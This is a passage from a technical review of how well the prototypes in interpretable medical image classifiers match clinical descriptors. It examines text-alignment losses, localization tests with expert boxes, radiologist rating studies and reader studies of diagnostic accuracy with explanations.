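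Random errors in the instrument tend to reduce agreement, so agreement clearly above a shuffled baseline would suggest that the true correspondence is closer than the measured one. Systematic errors can instead increase agreement. In the example of 100 masses, suppose a researcher scores prototypes using the labels that always put "spiculated" and "irregular" together. A prototype that responds only to irregular shape would then score higher for "spiculated margin" than one that responds only to spicules. The first would have a purity of 1.0. The second would draw its patches from all 40 spiculated masses, of which 32 are irregular, so its expected purity would be 0.8.

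Researchers can measure these errors before naming any prototypes. With a dataset such as CBIS-DDSM, they could assemble groups of ten patches that experts have labelled "spiculated", and other groups from masses that are irregular but not spiculated. They would then run each group through the naming procedure as if it were a prototype. If only 60% of the spiculated groups were named "spiculated margin", a classifier whose prototypes all responded perfectly to spicules should also score about 60%, and a score of 55% would be no reason to reject it. If the irregular groups were given that name just as often, even a score of 100% would not show that the prototypes respond to spicules.

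## Training prototypes to match descriptors

The tests described so far assign descriptors to prototypes after training. Some classifiers are instead trained partly to make their prototypes match descriptors. This could be an improvement, since there is more reason to call a prototype "spiculated margin" if it learned from labelled examples of spiculated margins than if it was given the name afterwards. But a high alignment score may then show only that the training worked, and some ways of raising the score have nothing to do with what is in the images.

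### A loss that contains no image

*GRAPE* describes a chest X-ray classifier with 100 prototypes for each finding, such as active tuberculosis. A medical text encoder converts a written description of finding $k$ into a vector $t_k$ of 768 numbers. Prototypes have only 256 numbers, so a matrix $W$ projects the text vector into their space. The result, rescaled to length 1, is the finding's text anchor. The alignment loss is one minus the cosine between each prototype $p_{km}$ and its anchor, averaged over $K$ findings and $M$ prototypes per finding:

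$$\hat t_k=\frac{Wt_k}{\lVert Wt_k\rVert},\qquad L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(1-\cos(p_{km},\hat t_k)\big)$$

Training leaves the text encoder unchanged but adjusts both the prototypes and $W$. After training, the mean cosine was 0.995 on TBX11K, a collection of tuberculosis X-rays, and 0.992 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so these look like nearly perfect matches.

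However, the loss contains no image, and a two-dimensional example shows why that matters. Suppose the text vectors for "spiculated margin" and "circumscribed margin" are $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$. One prototype, at $(1,\,0)$, responds to spicules, and another, at $(0,\,1)$, responds to smooth edges. Consider two possible projections:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-4/3\\0&5/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&5/3\\1&-4/3\end{pmatrix}$$

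$W$ sends each text vector to the right prototype, and $W'$ sends each to the wrong one. Both give a loss of exactly zero.

The same is possible with more findings. If the columns of a matrix $T$ are the text vectors and the columns of $P$ are any desired prototype directions, then $W=P(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top$ maps every text vector exactly to its chosen direction, as long as no text vector is a linear combination of the others. This also works when the phrases are meaningless or the text encoder misrepresents the descriptors. The projection in *GRAPE* has 196,608 adjustable numbers, while matching 14 anchors to 14 chosen directions imposes only 3,584 conditions.

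In the tuberculosis data, the prototypes for one of the three findings, called simply "pulmonary tuberculosis", closely matched its description even though no image was labelled positive for it. The mean cosine of 0.995 across all 300 prototypes includes the 100 for this finding, which must average at least about 0.985 even if the other 200 matched their anchors perfectly.

The loss pushes all 100 prototypes for a finding in the same direction, because they share an anchor. Two prototypes of the same finding had a mean cosine of 0.990 on TBX11K and 0.984 on the NIH images. These are the squares of the prototypes' cosines with their anchor, 0.995 and 0.992, as we would expect if every prototype were the anchor plus a small random deviation. In effect, each finding has one prototype instead of 100, which is a poor fit for a disease that can show as a cavity in one patient and scattered nodules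 in another.

*GRAPE* attributes this collapse to the alignment loss, though it gives no cosines for prototypes trained without that loss. The loss had a weight of only 0.01 in training because the code applied a factor of 0.1 twice. It still came very close to its minimum, which suggests that it is easy to satisfy.

The prototypes can learn what a finding looks like only from a second loss, which uses image labels and needs no text. This loss pulls features from an image labelled "active tuberculosis" towards that finding's prototypes and away from the others.

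### Whether the text improved localization

Expert boxes around lesions provide a test that cannot be passed by adjusting $W$ to lower the alignment loss. *GRAPE* reports that the strongest response for a finding fell inside the box for that finding in only about 7 to 14% of cases. On TBX11K, a randomly chosen location would fall inside the box in about 6% of cases. The paper attributes the low rates to the coarse 7 by 7 grid on which the prototypes respond.

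The table shows the hit rate on TBX11K with and without text alignment, averaged over three training runs. The two rows differ in the final layer that turns prototype scores into a diagnosis.

| Final layer | Without text alignment | With text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.077 ± 0.016 | 0.097 ± 0.044 |
| Graph-based | 0.117 ± 0.045 | 0.087 ± 0.033 |

With the linear layer, text alignment raised the rate from 0.077 to 0.097, or about four more hits among 207 marked findings, which is well within the spread between runs. With the graph-based layer, text alignment led to about six fewer hits. The final layer only takes the prototype scores as input and can't change where prototypes respond, so it can't explain the difference between 0.077 and 0.117 in the first column. That difference most likely comes from variation between training runs, and it is twice as large as the apparent benefit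 of the text.

Text anchors might still help a user add a new finding from a few examples. To test this, the researchers discarded one finding's prototypes and started again from either its text anchor or a random direction. With five example images, the hit rate for active tuberculosis was 0.069 from the text anchor and 0.108 from the random direction. For healed tuberculosis, it was 0.054 from the text anchor and 0.039 from the random direction. *GRAPE* calls the comparison inconclusive. The test should have favoured the text anchor, because $W$ had already learned the discarded prototypes' positions.

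### Text that varies from image to image

*MedCORE* does include the image in its alignment loss. It uses five criteria for each type of image, such as border irregularity for skin lesions. For criterion $k$, the network computes a vector $v_k$ from the image, and the loss rewards it for being closer to that criterion's text than to the texts of the other four:

$$L=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(v_k\cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v_k\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

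Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the texts. The loss uses the same $t_k$ for every image. The paper's example for the border criterion is "irregular, asymmetric border with notching", so the loss pulls the border vector towards that phrase even when the lesion is a harmless mole with a smooth, round edge. The network could lower the loss by encoding which criterion a vector belongs to, without encoding whether the feature is present.

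The prototypes don't fill this gap. For each criterion and diagnosis, *MedCORE* keeps a running average of $v_k$ over images with that diagnosis. The melanoma prototype for "border" therefore summarises whatever the border vector contains in melanomas, which might include colour.

*MedCORE* reports how well the model classifies images and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, but it doesn't test the criteria themselves. Removing text alignment lowered the average F1 score from 87.0 to 85.6. Better classification is only weak evidence that the criteria have their intended clinical meaning, since random words helped CLIP about as much as real descriptors did. One of the three datasets, a set of retinal photographs, includes expert lesion annotations that could have been used to check which image regions the model uses for each criterion. The paper leaves expert-checked annotations of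 the criteria to future work.

The text is more informative if it differs between patients. In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide the reports of 203,602 chest X-ray examinations into passages on 19 topics, such as the heart and pneumothorax. For each topic, a network learned to match an image to the passage from its own report rather than passages from other reports. All the candidate passages are about the same topic, so the topic alone isn't enough to identify the right one. The network has no prototypes, but researchers could train prototypes on the same principle.

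Drexel and colleagues then tested the network, which was trained without outlines, against expert outlines on X-rays from another hospital. Its strongest response fell inside the outline in 75% of cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), compared with 17% for an earlier image-text model. For an enlarged heart the figure was 98%, but the heart's predictable position makes a high score easier to achieve. For pneumothorax it was only 10%, even though the network detected the condition with an AUC of 0.973. The researchers suspect that the network relied on context such as chest tubes, because the thin line that marks a pneumothorax is barely visible at the resolution they used.

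### Learning from labels and testing with boxes

*GRAPE* extends an earlier design that uses no text at all. Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, start with labels that say which findings an X-ray contains but not where they are. A network learns to predict these labels, and produces a map of how strongly each cell $u$ supports finding $k$. The method, known as CSR, turns the map into weights $a^k_u$ that sum to 1 and averages the cell vectors:

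$$v^k=\sum_u a^k_u\,z_u$$

CSR then learns 100 prototypes for each finding by pulling these averages towards their own finding's prototypes and away from those of other findings. Like ProtoPNet, it then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image and computes the diagnosis from the prototype scores.

CSR never uses lesion boxes in training, so the boxes provide separate evidence of where its prototypes respond. The table gives the percentage of hits on tuberculosis lesions in TBX11K and the percentages that *GRAPE* later reported for its own versions of the same designs.

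| Model | Huy and colleagues | *GRAPE* |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 8.8 | – |
| PIP-Net | 19.5 | 5.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 55.1 | 5.5 |
| CSR | 60.9 | 7.7 |
| CSR after a doctor removed prototypes | 79.5 | – |

In the first column, the models trained on labelled findings did far better than the two trained only on diagnoses. Most of the benefit seems to come from the labels, since the concept bottleneck model reached 55.1% without any prototypes.

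The doctor's contribution, removing only 14 of 1,400 prototypes, raised the hit rate by almost 19 points. The test covers only the prototype that contributes most to the tuberculosis diagnosis, so a few bad prototypes with large weights could have caused many of the misses. The F1 score for diagnosis fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0, and Huy and colleagues suspect that some of the original model's accuracy came from shortcuts.

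These results are harder to rely on because, as the second column shows, the same designs scored far lower on the same dataset when other researchers trained and tested them. The two groups scored different maps and trained the models differently, but neither paper explains the tenfold gap. Hit rates are therefore most useful for comparing models within one study, and even the best one measures only location.

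### Learning from radiologists' ratings of each feature

Testing individual descriptors requires a label for each one. LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung CT scans, includes such labels. Up to four radiologists rated each nodule on eight features, including spiculation, lobulation and margin sharpness, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. They also rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant.

In *Proto-Caps*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that represents each of the eight features with a capsule, a vector of 16 numbers. Each feature also has its own prototypes, 16 for each possible rating. Training moves a capsule towards prototypes with the correct rating and away from the rest. For a new nodule, the model finds the nearest prototype for each feature and predicts that prototype's rating. It then computes malignancy from the eight chosen prototype vectors.

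The researchers tested the model's predicted ratings on patients whose scans they had not used for training. A predicted rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' average. The model was correct 89.0% of the time for spiculation and 92.2% on average across the features. This is better evidence than cosine similarity to a learned anchor, because training could not change the radiologists' ratings of new patients to match the model's predictions.

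The measure is lenient, though. A model that always predicted 2 would be correct for every nodule rated from 1 to 3, and the paper doesn't report how such a model would score. It also doesn't test whether the model can distinguish spiculation from features that may accompany it, such as lobulation.

Gallée and colleagues also varied how many training samples had feature ratings. The averages across features in this table are calculated from their individual results.

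| Samples with feature ratings | Spiculation (%) | Average of eight features (%) | Malignancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| 1% (190 samples) | 88.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| None | – | – | 92.4 |

The model predicted malignancy about equally well when it had learned none of the features, so its accuracy is no evidence that it uses them. Agreement on the features didn't fall when the number of rated samples dropped from about 19,000 to 190. Perhaps a few examples are enough to learn the features, which would be good news because expert labels are expensive, or perhaps the one-point tolerance hides real differences.

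Two further experiments tested whether the feature explanations reflect the malignancy prediction. In one, the researchers used which feature ratings were correct to predict whether the malignancy rating was also correct. These predictions were right 94.1% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence of a strong relationship. But the malignancy rating was correct in 93.1% of cases, so always guessing "correct" would have done almost as well.

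The other experiment compared the weights the model learned for predicting a feature from its capsule with the weights for predicting malignancy from the same capsule. The sizes of the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.62. Both predictions evidently use many of the same numbers, but the malignancy prediction could still use information unrelated to the feature. The finished model doesn't use the feature-prediction weights, because it takes each feature rating from the nearest prototype.

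### A table of prototype images and their concepts

In CSR and Proto-Caps, a prototype's vector may contain information that a doctor can't see in the displayed image. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, designed a model that limits this problem. They didn't design it for medicine, and their datasets contain celebrities' faces, birds, pairs of coloured handwritten digits, and computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

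The model usually begins by dividing an image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a photograph of a face. It compares each part $x_i$ with all the prototypes and assigns the part a probability $q_j(x_i)$ of matching prototype $j$. Each prototype has a probability $\pi_{j,c}$ of showing concept $c$, so the probability that the part shows the concept is

$$P(c\mid x_i)=\sum_j q_j(x_i)\,\pi_{j,c}$$

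The model rounds this to yes or no, and predicts the class from the rounded answers alone.

Users can inspect each prototype's image and concepts in a "concept alignment table", which has one row per prototype. One row for the face data pairs an image of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". In a mammogram version, a row might pair an image of a mass with "spiculated margin" and "irregular shape". The model would then predict a spiculated margin for any image part that sufficiently resembled a prototype with that concept in its row.

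To stop a prototype from carrying hidden information, the model converts the prototype's vector $e_j$ into an image and then converts that image back into a vector:

$$e'_j=f_{\text{enc}}\big(f_{\text{image}}(e_j)\big)$$

It uses only $e'_j$ to match parts and predict concepts. If $e_j$ had recorded which hospital a scan came from, $e'_j$ would lack that information unless it also appeared in the image. Halfway through training, the model replaces each generated image with the most similar real part from the training set, so that users don't have to interpret an artificial picture. Neither step rules out image patterns too faint for a person to notice.

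Users can edit the table by correcting a prototype's concepts, deleting the prototype or adding a new one. Colamonaco and colleagues tested the first two edits on the coloured digits. They relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training and validation data, which gave some prototypes the wrong concepts. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The test images had correct labels, so the higher accuracy means the model predicted the true concepts more often.

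Telling an indistinct margin from a spiculated one takes a radiologist's expertise, unlike telling a 3 from a 1. The bird photographs might have provided a harder test than the digits, since many of their concepts are subtle, but the researchers treated each photograph as a single part and gave the model another network's vectors instead of the images. The re-encoding step therefore reconstructed vectors, so it didn't guarantee that a prototype's information was visible in a picture.

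Even a correct table can't show whether a prototype responds to spicules rather than density, because a picture of a spiculated mass shows both. Correcting the concepts in a table row renames the prototype without changing what the network compares.

### What counts as separate evidence

If the same model labels both the training and test images, its systematic errors can appear in both sets of labels, so using new images does not by itself make the test independent of training.

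A second experiment by Gallée and colleagues avoided this problem. They trained Proto-Caps on chest X-rays with labels that a program had extracted from reports, and tested it on images labelled by expert radiologists. Its yes-or-no answers were correct 69.3% of the time for fluid around the lung, 59.9% for medical devices and 48.0% for a widened central chest, which is worse than random guessing. It scored 100% for fractures, but a model that never reported a fracture could do the same if the test set contained none. Some of the errors may also be due to the small size of the images (64 by 64 pixels) rather than the labels.

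As an additional control for a model trained on text, researchers could assign the descriptions to the wrong findings and retrain the model. The cosine in *GRAPE* should be about as high as before, because $W$ can fit the wrong descriptions just as easily. If agreement with expert boxes or ratings fell, that would be evidence that the descriptions' content had contributed to that agreement. Any test has to measure alignment on evidence that training did not use.

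## Clinicians' ratings of prototypes and studies of their diagnoses

Clinicians can provide such evidence, as long as their judgements are not used to train the classifier. Some researchers ask clinicians to rate whether prototypes look medically meaningful. Others have clinicians diagnose images with and without explanations, and check whether the diagnoses improve.

### Ratings of breast prototypes

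For the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, Gianluca Carloni trained a ProtoPNet to tell malignant from benign breast masses in CBIS-DDSM mammograms. The model classified 68.5% of test images correctly. A radiologist with 16 years of experience then gave scores from 1 to 5 in three tasks.

In the first task, she looked at prototypes alongside the training images they came from and scored how specific each was to its class. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones. Carloni doesn't report how many she rated. The final network had 18 malignant and 11 benign prototypes. She probably didn't rate them all, since half of 11 isn't a whole number.

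The second and third tasks used 15 benign and 15 malignant test images. She judged the network's best-matching patch to be clinically similar to its prototype in 20 of the 30 images. She then saw each diagnosis with the two most similar prototypes, and found the explanation convincing for 89% of the masses that the network classified as malignant and 50% of those it classified as benign.

The 89% is less reassuring than it looks, because about a third of the masses that the network called malignant in the whole test set were benign. If the 30 images were typical, more than a fifth of the explanations for "malignant" satisfied the radiologist even though the diagnosis was wrong. She was scoring whether each explanation picked out the relevant regions, so she may have approved some explanations without agreeing with the diagnosis.

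The average scores in the first task, 4.4 for malignant prototypes and 2.8 for benign ones, also call for caution because Carloni weights each rating by its own value, which favours high ratings. With this formula, ratings of 1 and 5 average 4.3 instead of 3.

Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, ran similar tasks for digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of image slices. Their ProtoPNet learned from a dataset of only 101 patients. Two radiologists rated five prototypes from each class and 22 matches between a lesion and a prototype. They also rated their trust in 22 diagnoses, each shown with the five most similar prototypes. The table counts scores of 3 or more out of 5.

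| What the radiologists rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Similarity of lesion and prototype | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Trust in the diagnosis | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 |

With tomosynthesis, the benign prototypes did better, the reverse of the mammogram result. Carloni had suggested that radiologists can recognise a suspicious margin from one view but need to look carefully at two views to call a mass benign. That explanation seems to apply to tomosynthesis too, so the reversal counts against it. But with five prototypes per class, changing a single rating moves the result by 20 percentage points, and both patterns may be accidents of one training run. The two radiologists also differed considerably in how much they trusted the same 22 diagnoses, a disagreement that a study with one rater can't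 reveal.

Carloni's radiologist had to know each prototype's class to score how well the prototype fitted it. Berti and colleagues asked whether the prototypes were relevant markers for distinguishing benign from malignant lesions, and they don't report hiding the class. A radiologist who knows that a patch comes from a cancer may find it more suspicious than she otherwise would.

Neither study reports using decoys, patches that the network did not select as prototypes. Without them, the ratings have no chance baseline. Berti and colleagues trained their classifier on images cropped to the lesion, so a random patch would usually show part of the lesion. If radiologists would accept 80% of random patches from malignant masses, their acceptance of 88% of malignant prototypes would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

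### What a rater can and can't judge

Unlike an automatic purity score, a clinician can consider visible features that nobody has labelled, such as dense tissue, a scanning artefact or something the lexicon has no word for. One of the tomosynthesis radiologists commented that parts of the explanations didn't fit the signs radiologists learn to look for.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) collected similar comments on a modified ProtoPNet that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. One participant noticed that the highlighted box was sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the forehead, and that some boxes lay where artefacts make the image unreadable to a person. Researchers can use such comments to identify prototypes that are inconsistent or may depend on artefacts, then test them directly.

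However, raters see only the patch, not what the network computes from it, so they can't tell whether a prototype responds to a mass's spicules or to its bright centre. A low rating also doesn't show that the network is using something medically irrelevant. The tomosynthesis radiologist guessed that the computer might be processing the grey levels differently from a person, which is possible, but she couldn't check this by looking at patches.

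Asking a radiologist whether a prototype is specific to malignant masses tests its link to the diagnosis. She could answer yes because of the margin, the density or a general look of malignancy, so her score is evidence that the prototype matches "spiculated margin" only if she also says which descriptor the patches share.

### Nine radiologists and MUP-Net

Studies of diagnosis measure how clinicians use an explanation rather than what they think of it. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype classifier, MUP-Net, with nine radiologists. MUP-Net combines three kinds of breast ultrasound, which show tissue structure, blood flow and stiffness. Its prototypes could come only from lesions whose BI-RADS category clearly agreed with the biopsy result, so they were fairly typical examples of benign and malignant disease.

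The radiologists first assessed 60 benign and 60 malignant lesions without the model's help. They then saw its predicted probability of cancer, the matching prototypes and each prototype's contribution to the prediction, and could revise their answers. Their average accuracy in distinguishing benign from malignant lesions rose from 73.7% to 78.7%. Seven radiologists improved, and the two most experienced stayed at 84.2% and 85.0%. The three most junior gained 7.5 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the three most senior.

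In 310 of the 1,080 readings, the radiologists changed either the BI-RADS category or their preference for benign or malignant. The following totals are sums of the published counts for each reader.

| | Benign lesions | Malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 425 | 345 |
| Moved towards malignant | 42 | 157 |
| Moved towards benign | 73 | 38 |

230 changes went in the right direction and 80 in the wrong one. Many of these changes did not affect whether the radiologist would recommend a biopsy. The average biopsy rate fell from 55.0% to 50.4% for benign lesions and rose from 91.7% to 94.1% for malignant ones. Yan and colleagues write that eight of the nine radiologists recommended more biopsies of malignant lesions, but their figures show an increase for three, no change for five and a decrease for one.

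The improvement could have come entirely from the predicted probability. On the full test set, MUP-Net correctly classified 75.2% of malignant lesions and 91.8% of benign ones, which would give an accuracy of 83.5% on equal numbers of each. Suppose that the radiologists ignored the prototypes and, whenever they disagreed with the network, tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt its answer. Their expected accuracy would be

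$$\tfrac12\times73.7\%+\tfrac12\times83.5\%=78.6\%$$

which is almost exactly what they achieved. They presumably didn't toss coins, but the result doesn't require the prototypes to have helped at all. A second look at each lesion may also have helped, since no radiologists reassessed the lesions without the network.

Yan and colleagues also ran a test in which readers received only the probability, and they report better assessments when readers had the prototypes and contribution scores as well. This comparison is more relevant, and it suggests that the explanations helped. The prototypes could have helped as textbook examples, which would fit the larger gains among junior radiologists. Comparing a new case with a typical malignant lesion is useful regardless of which of the lesion's features the network responded to.

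It is less clear how the explanations affected reliance on wrong advice. Yan and colleagues report that when the network leaned towards the wrong diagnosis, most readers answering a questionnaire rejected its probability but agreed that the prototypes resembled the lesion. They suggest that prototypes could help radiologists keep to a correct first opinion. But the totals above don't show how many of the 80 changes for the worse followed a wrong prediction.

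### Adding the explanation after the prediction

Nicolson and colleagues measured the effect of a network's estimates separately from the effect of its explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its prototypes and heatmaps as well. At least 24 hours passed between stages. The average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the estimate, and 14.3 days when they also had the prototypes and heatmaps. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

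The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these individual changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates. However, they usually estimate age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, not by eye.

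Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often participants relied on the network appropriately. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's unaided estimate, or didn't move towards it when it was no closer. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which again was not a significant difference. Participants nevertheless became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

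A larger study found a small benefit from explanations that name clinical features. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 skin lesions each, first with an AI's prediction and then with an explanation that named features and marked their location. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% ($p=0.013$). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

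Nie and colleagues also showed clinicians the explanation only after a first judgement in their study of ConceptCLIP, the image-text model discussed earlier. Eight clinicians from pathology, ultrasound and radiology made 252 assessments of 92 cases. In each assessment, the clinician judged the case from the image and the model's prediction, then judged it again after seeing a heatmap of where the model located the relevant concepts. Accuracy in identifying clinical findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2%, a net gain of about 20 correct assessments.

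The prediction alone can't explain that increase, because the clinicians already had it. But they always saw the heatmap second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again. The same is true of the explanation stages in the other two studies. The heatmap may also have helped by pointing to a finding the clinician had overlooked. That would be useful in practice, but a heatmap from a separate model with no influence on the prediction would work just as well.

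The explanations changed trust in the desired direction, most clearly in radiology, where they raised the average trust score by 1.25 points when the prediction was correct and lowered it by 1.08 points when it was wrong. They evidently helped radiologists judge which predictions to believe. This isn't direct evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap from a separate, more accurate model could also expose errors. Radiologists may also trust a prediction less without rejecting it.

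An earlier study of prototypes, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), found a less welcome effect. Six radiologists saw 36 lung nodules with predictions from Proto-Caps, and half of the predictions were deliberately chosen to be wrong. For a third of the nodules they saw only the predicted malignancy, for another third they also saw scores for features such as spiculation, and for the rest they saw prototypes as well.

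Radiologists shown both scores and prototypes were most accurate when the network's prediction was right and least accurate when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the prediction was wrong. The prototypes seem to have made radiologists more likely to accept the network's predictions, right or wrong. The evidence is thin, because each kind of explanation came with a different set of 12 nodules, only six of which had wrong predictions, and the six shown with both scores and prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists also saw single flat images instead of the full scans they normally use.

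If this effect is real, it weakens the case for using clinicians' satisfaction to measure explanation quality. Five of the six radiologists said the feature scores tended to help them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes, even though the prototypes may have led them towards wrong diagnoses.

### A blinded design

A better rating study would hide the class, the diagnosis and the origin of the patches. Each clinician would see sets of ten patches and write down the descriptor shared by the patches in each set, or "none". Some sets would come from the network's prototypes, and others would be decoys made of random patches from lesions of the same class. A third group would contain patches that experts had already labelled "spiculated", to check whether raters can recognise spicules in such small patches.

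Suppose raters write "spiculated margin" for 12 of 20 malignant prototypes and 9 of 20 decoy sets. The prototypes then match the descriptor hardly better than chance, even though 60% of them received that name. If the raters gave that name to only 2 of the 20 decoy sets, the same 12 prototypes would be good evidence that the network groups spiculated masses together. At least two clinicians should rate every set independently, because a name that one radiologist gives and another rejects is a weak basis for an explanation.

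The study of diagnoses needs a different kind of decoy. Clinicians would first record an unaided diagnosis, because Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. They would then see each case again under one of four conditions. In the last, the decoys would be patches that the network had not used but that other clinicians had judged to resemble the lesion as closely as the real prototypes do. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

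| Shown after the first diagnosis | Accuracy when the network is right | Accuracy when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The image again | 80% | 60% |
| Prediction | 90% | 45% |
| Prediction and real prototypes | 93% | 52% |
| Prediction and substitute patches | 93% | 40% |

In this example, the prediction affects clinicians' accuracy most, raising it by 10 points when the prediction is right and lowering it by 15 when it is wrong. When the prediction is right, real and substitute prototype patches both add 3 points, so that gain does not depend on showing what the network used. When the prediction is wrong, the real patches help clinicians catch the error, with an accuracy of 52% compared with 40% for the substitutes. If those two figures were equal, any effect of the patches would come from showing plausible pictures of the predicted disease.

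Each clinician should see a given case under only one condition, and the conditions should rotate across clinicians so that every case appears under all four. This would keep researchers from mistaking the effects of practice or an unusually hard set of cases for an effect of the explanation. Researchers could tell the clinicians that some patches are substitutes without revealing which.

Such a study would have to be large. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes roughly 900 independent readings per condition, or 3,600 for four conditions. Thirty clinicians could provide these by reading 120 cases each. That is feasible, since *Fool Me Once?* (2024) collected 6,800 readings from 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays across four conditions. That study also took account of whether the prediction and the explanation were each correct, and found that explanations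 in words led to overreliance.

A study needs many cases in which the network is wrong to measure the effect of wrong advice. Gallée and colleagues included a higher proportion of these cases than usual, which reduces the total number of cases needed. However, clinicians who notice frequent errors may trust the network less than they would in practice.

Even if real prototypes clearly outperformed the substitutes, their names could still be wrong. For example, clinicians might make better diagnoses by comparing the margins of new lesions with those in the patches, even though the network had responded to density.

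## Audits of prototypes that match no clinical descriptor

Some prototypes match nothing in the lexicon. For example, about two thirds of the mammography prototypes that carried weight never landed on the centre of a lesion. An unmatched prototype may respond to a shortcut, such as a marker on the film, or to a real sign of disease that the lexicon does not list. It may also respond to a listed descriptor that the matching procedure missed. The explanation matters because a researcher would want to switch off a shortcut, study an unlisted sign and repair a faulty procedure.

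### Telling the explanations apart

The matching procedure is the easiest thing to check. If it can't match the right descriptor to groups of patches that experts have already labelled "spiculated", its failure to match one to a prototype is weak evidence that none fits. In *Patronus*, Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025) encountered such a failure with photographs of faces. They strengthened one prototype at a time in generated images and counted which words became more common in a captioning model's descriptions. For a prototype that added curly hair, "curly" appeared 409 more times across 672 images, but for one that added heavy eye make-up, only words about gender became more common.

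If the procedure works, the researcher can check whether the prototype still predicts the diagnosis in images from other hospitals. A marker that one hospital places on its cancer cases should predict nothing at a hospital where staff mark every film, but a real sign of disease should still predict the diagnosis. The check isn't conclusive, because hospitals can share habits and a real sign may be harder to see on another scanner.

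Another option is to retrain the network on data in which the suspected feature and the label are uncorrelated. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined a network without prototypes that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Their analysis suggested that the network relied on the person's sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This drop is consistent with reliance on sex, though the smaller training set may explain some of it. Editing the suspected feature in the image is a more direct test.

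Establishing that a prototype represents a real but unlisted sign requires more evidence. Clinicians who don't know the diagnosis would have to agree on what the patches share and find it in new images. That shared feature would then have to predict disease among patients whose known signs are similar. None of the audits described here completed all of these steps for any prototype.

### Patronus on chest X-rays

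Patronus is an image-generating model, not a classifier. It computes prototype scores from an image much as ProtoPNet does, then uses them to guide a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Weng and colleagues used 28,878 chest X-rays, one per patient, and 100 prototypes, and trained the model without diagnoses.

They then tested 23 attributes: four demographic ones, four about health or social circumstances, the presence of a pacemaker, and 14 disease-related labels. An attribute counted as captured if any single prototype's score predicted it with an AUROC (also called AUC) above 0.75. Single prototypes captured only age group, sex and the presence of a pacemaker, and none of the disease-related labels. The table compares single prototypes with a simple classifier that used all the prototype scores.

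| Attribute | Best single prototype | All prototypes together |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Age group (60 or over) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fluid around the lung | Not captured | 0.80 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | Not captured | 0.77 |
| Enlarged heart | Not captured | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia | Not captured | 0.61 |

For nine of the 14 disease-related labels, even the combined scores reached only 0.60 to 0.70, so a single prototype was unlikely to exceed 0.75. For the other five, the information was spread over several prototypes. Testing for one prototype per descriptor does not detect this, so the lack of matches is partly due to the test.

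The model was also trained to reproduce X-rays, which did not specifically require it to learn about disease. The shape of the rib cage affects far more of the image than a small lesion does. The result therefore shows which features are easy to learn from chest X-rays, but not which ones a diagnostic classifier uses.

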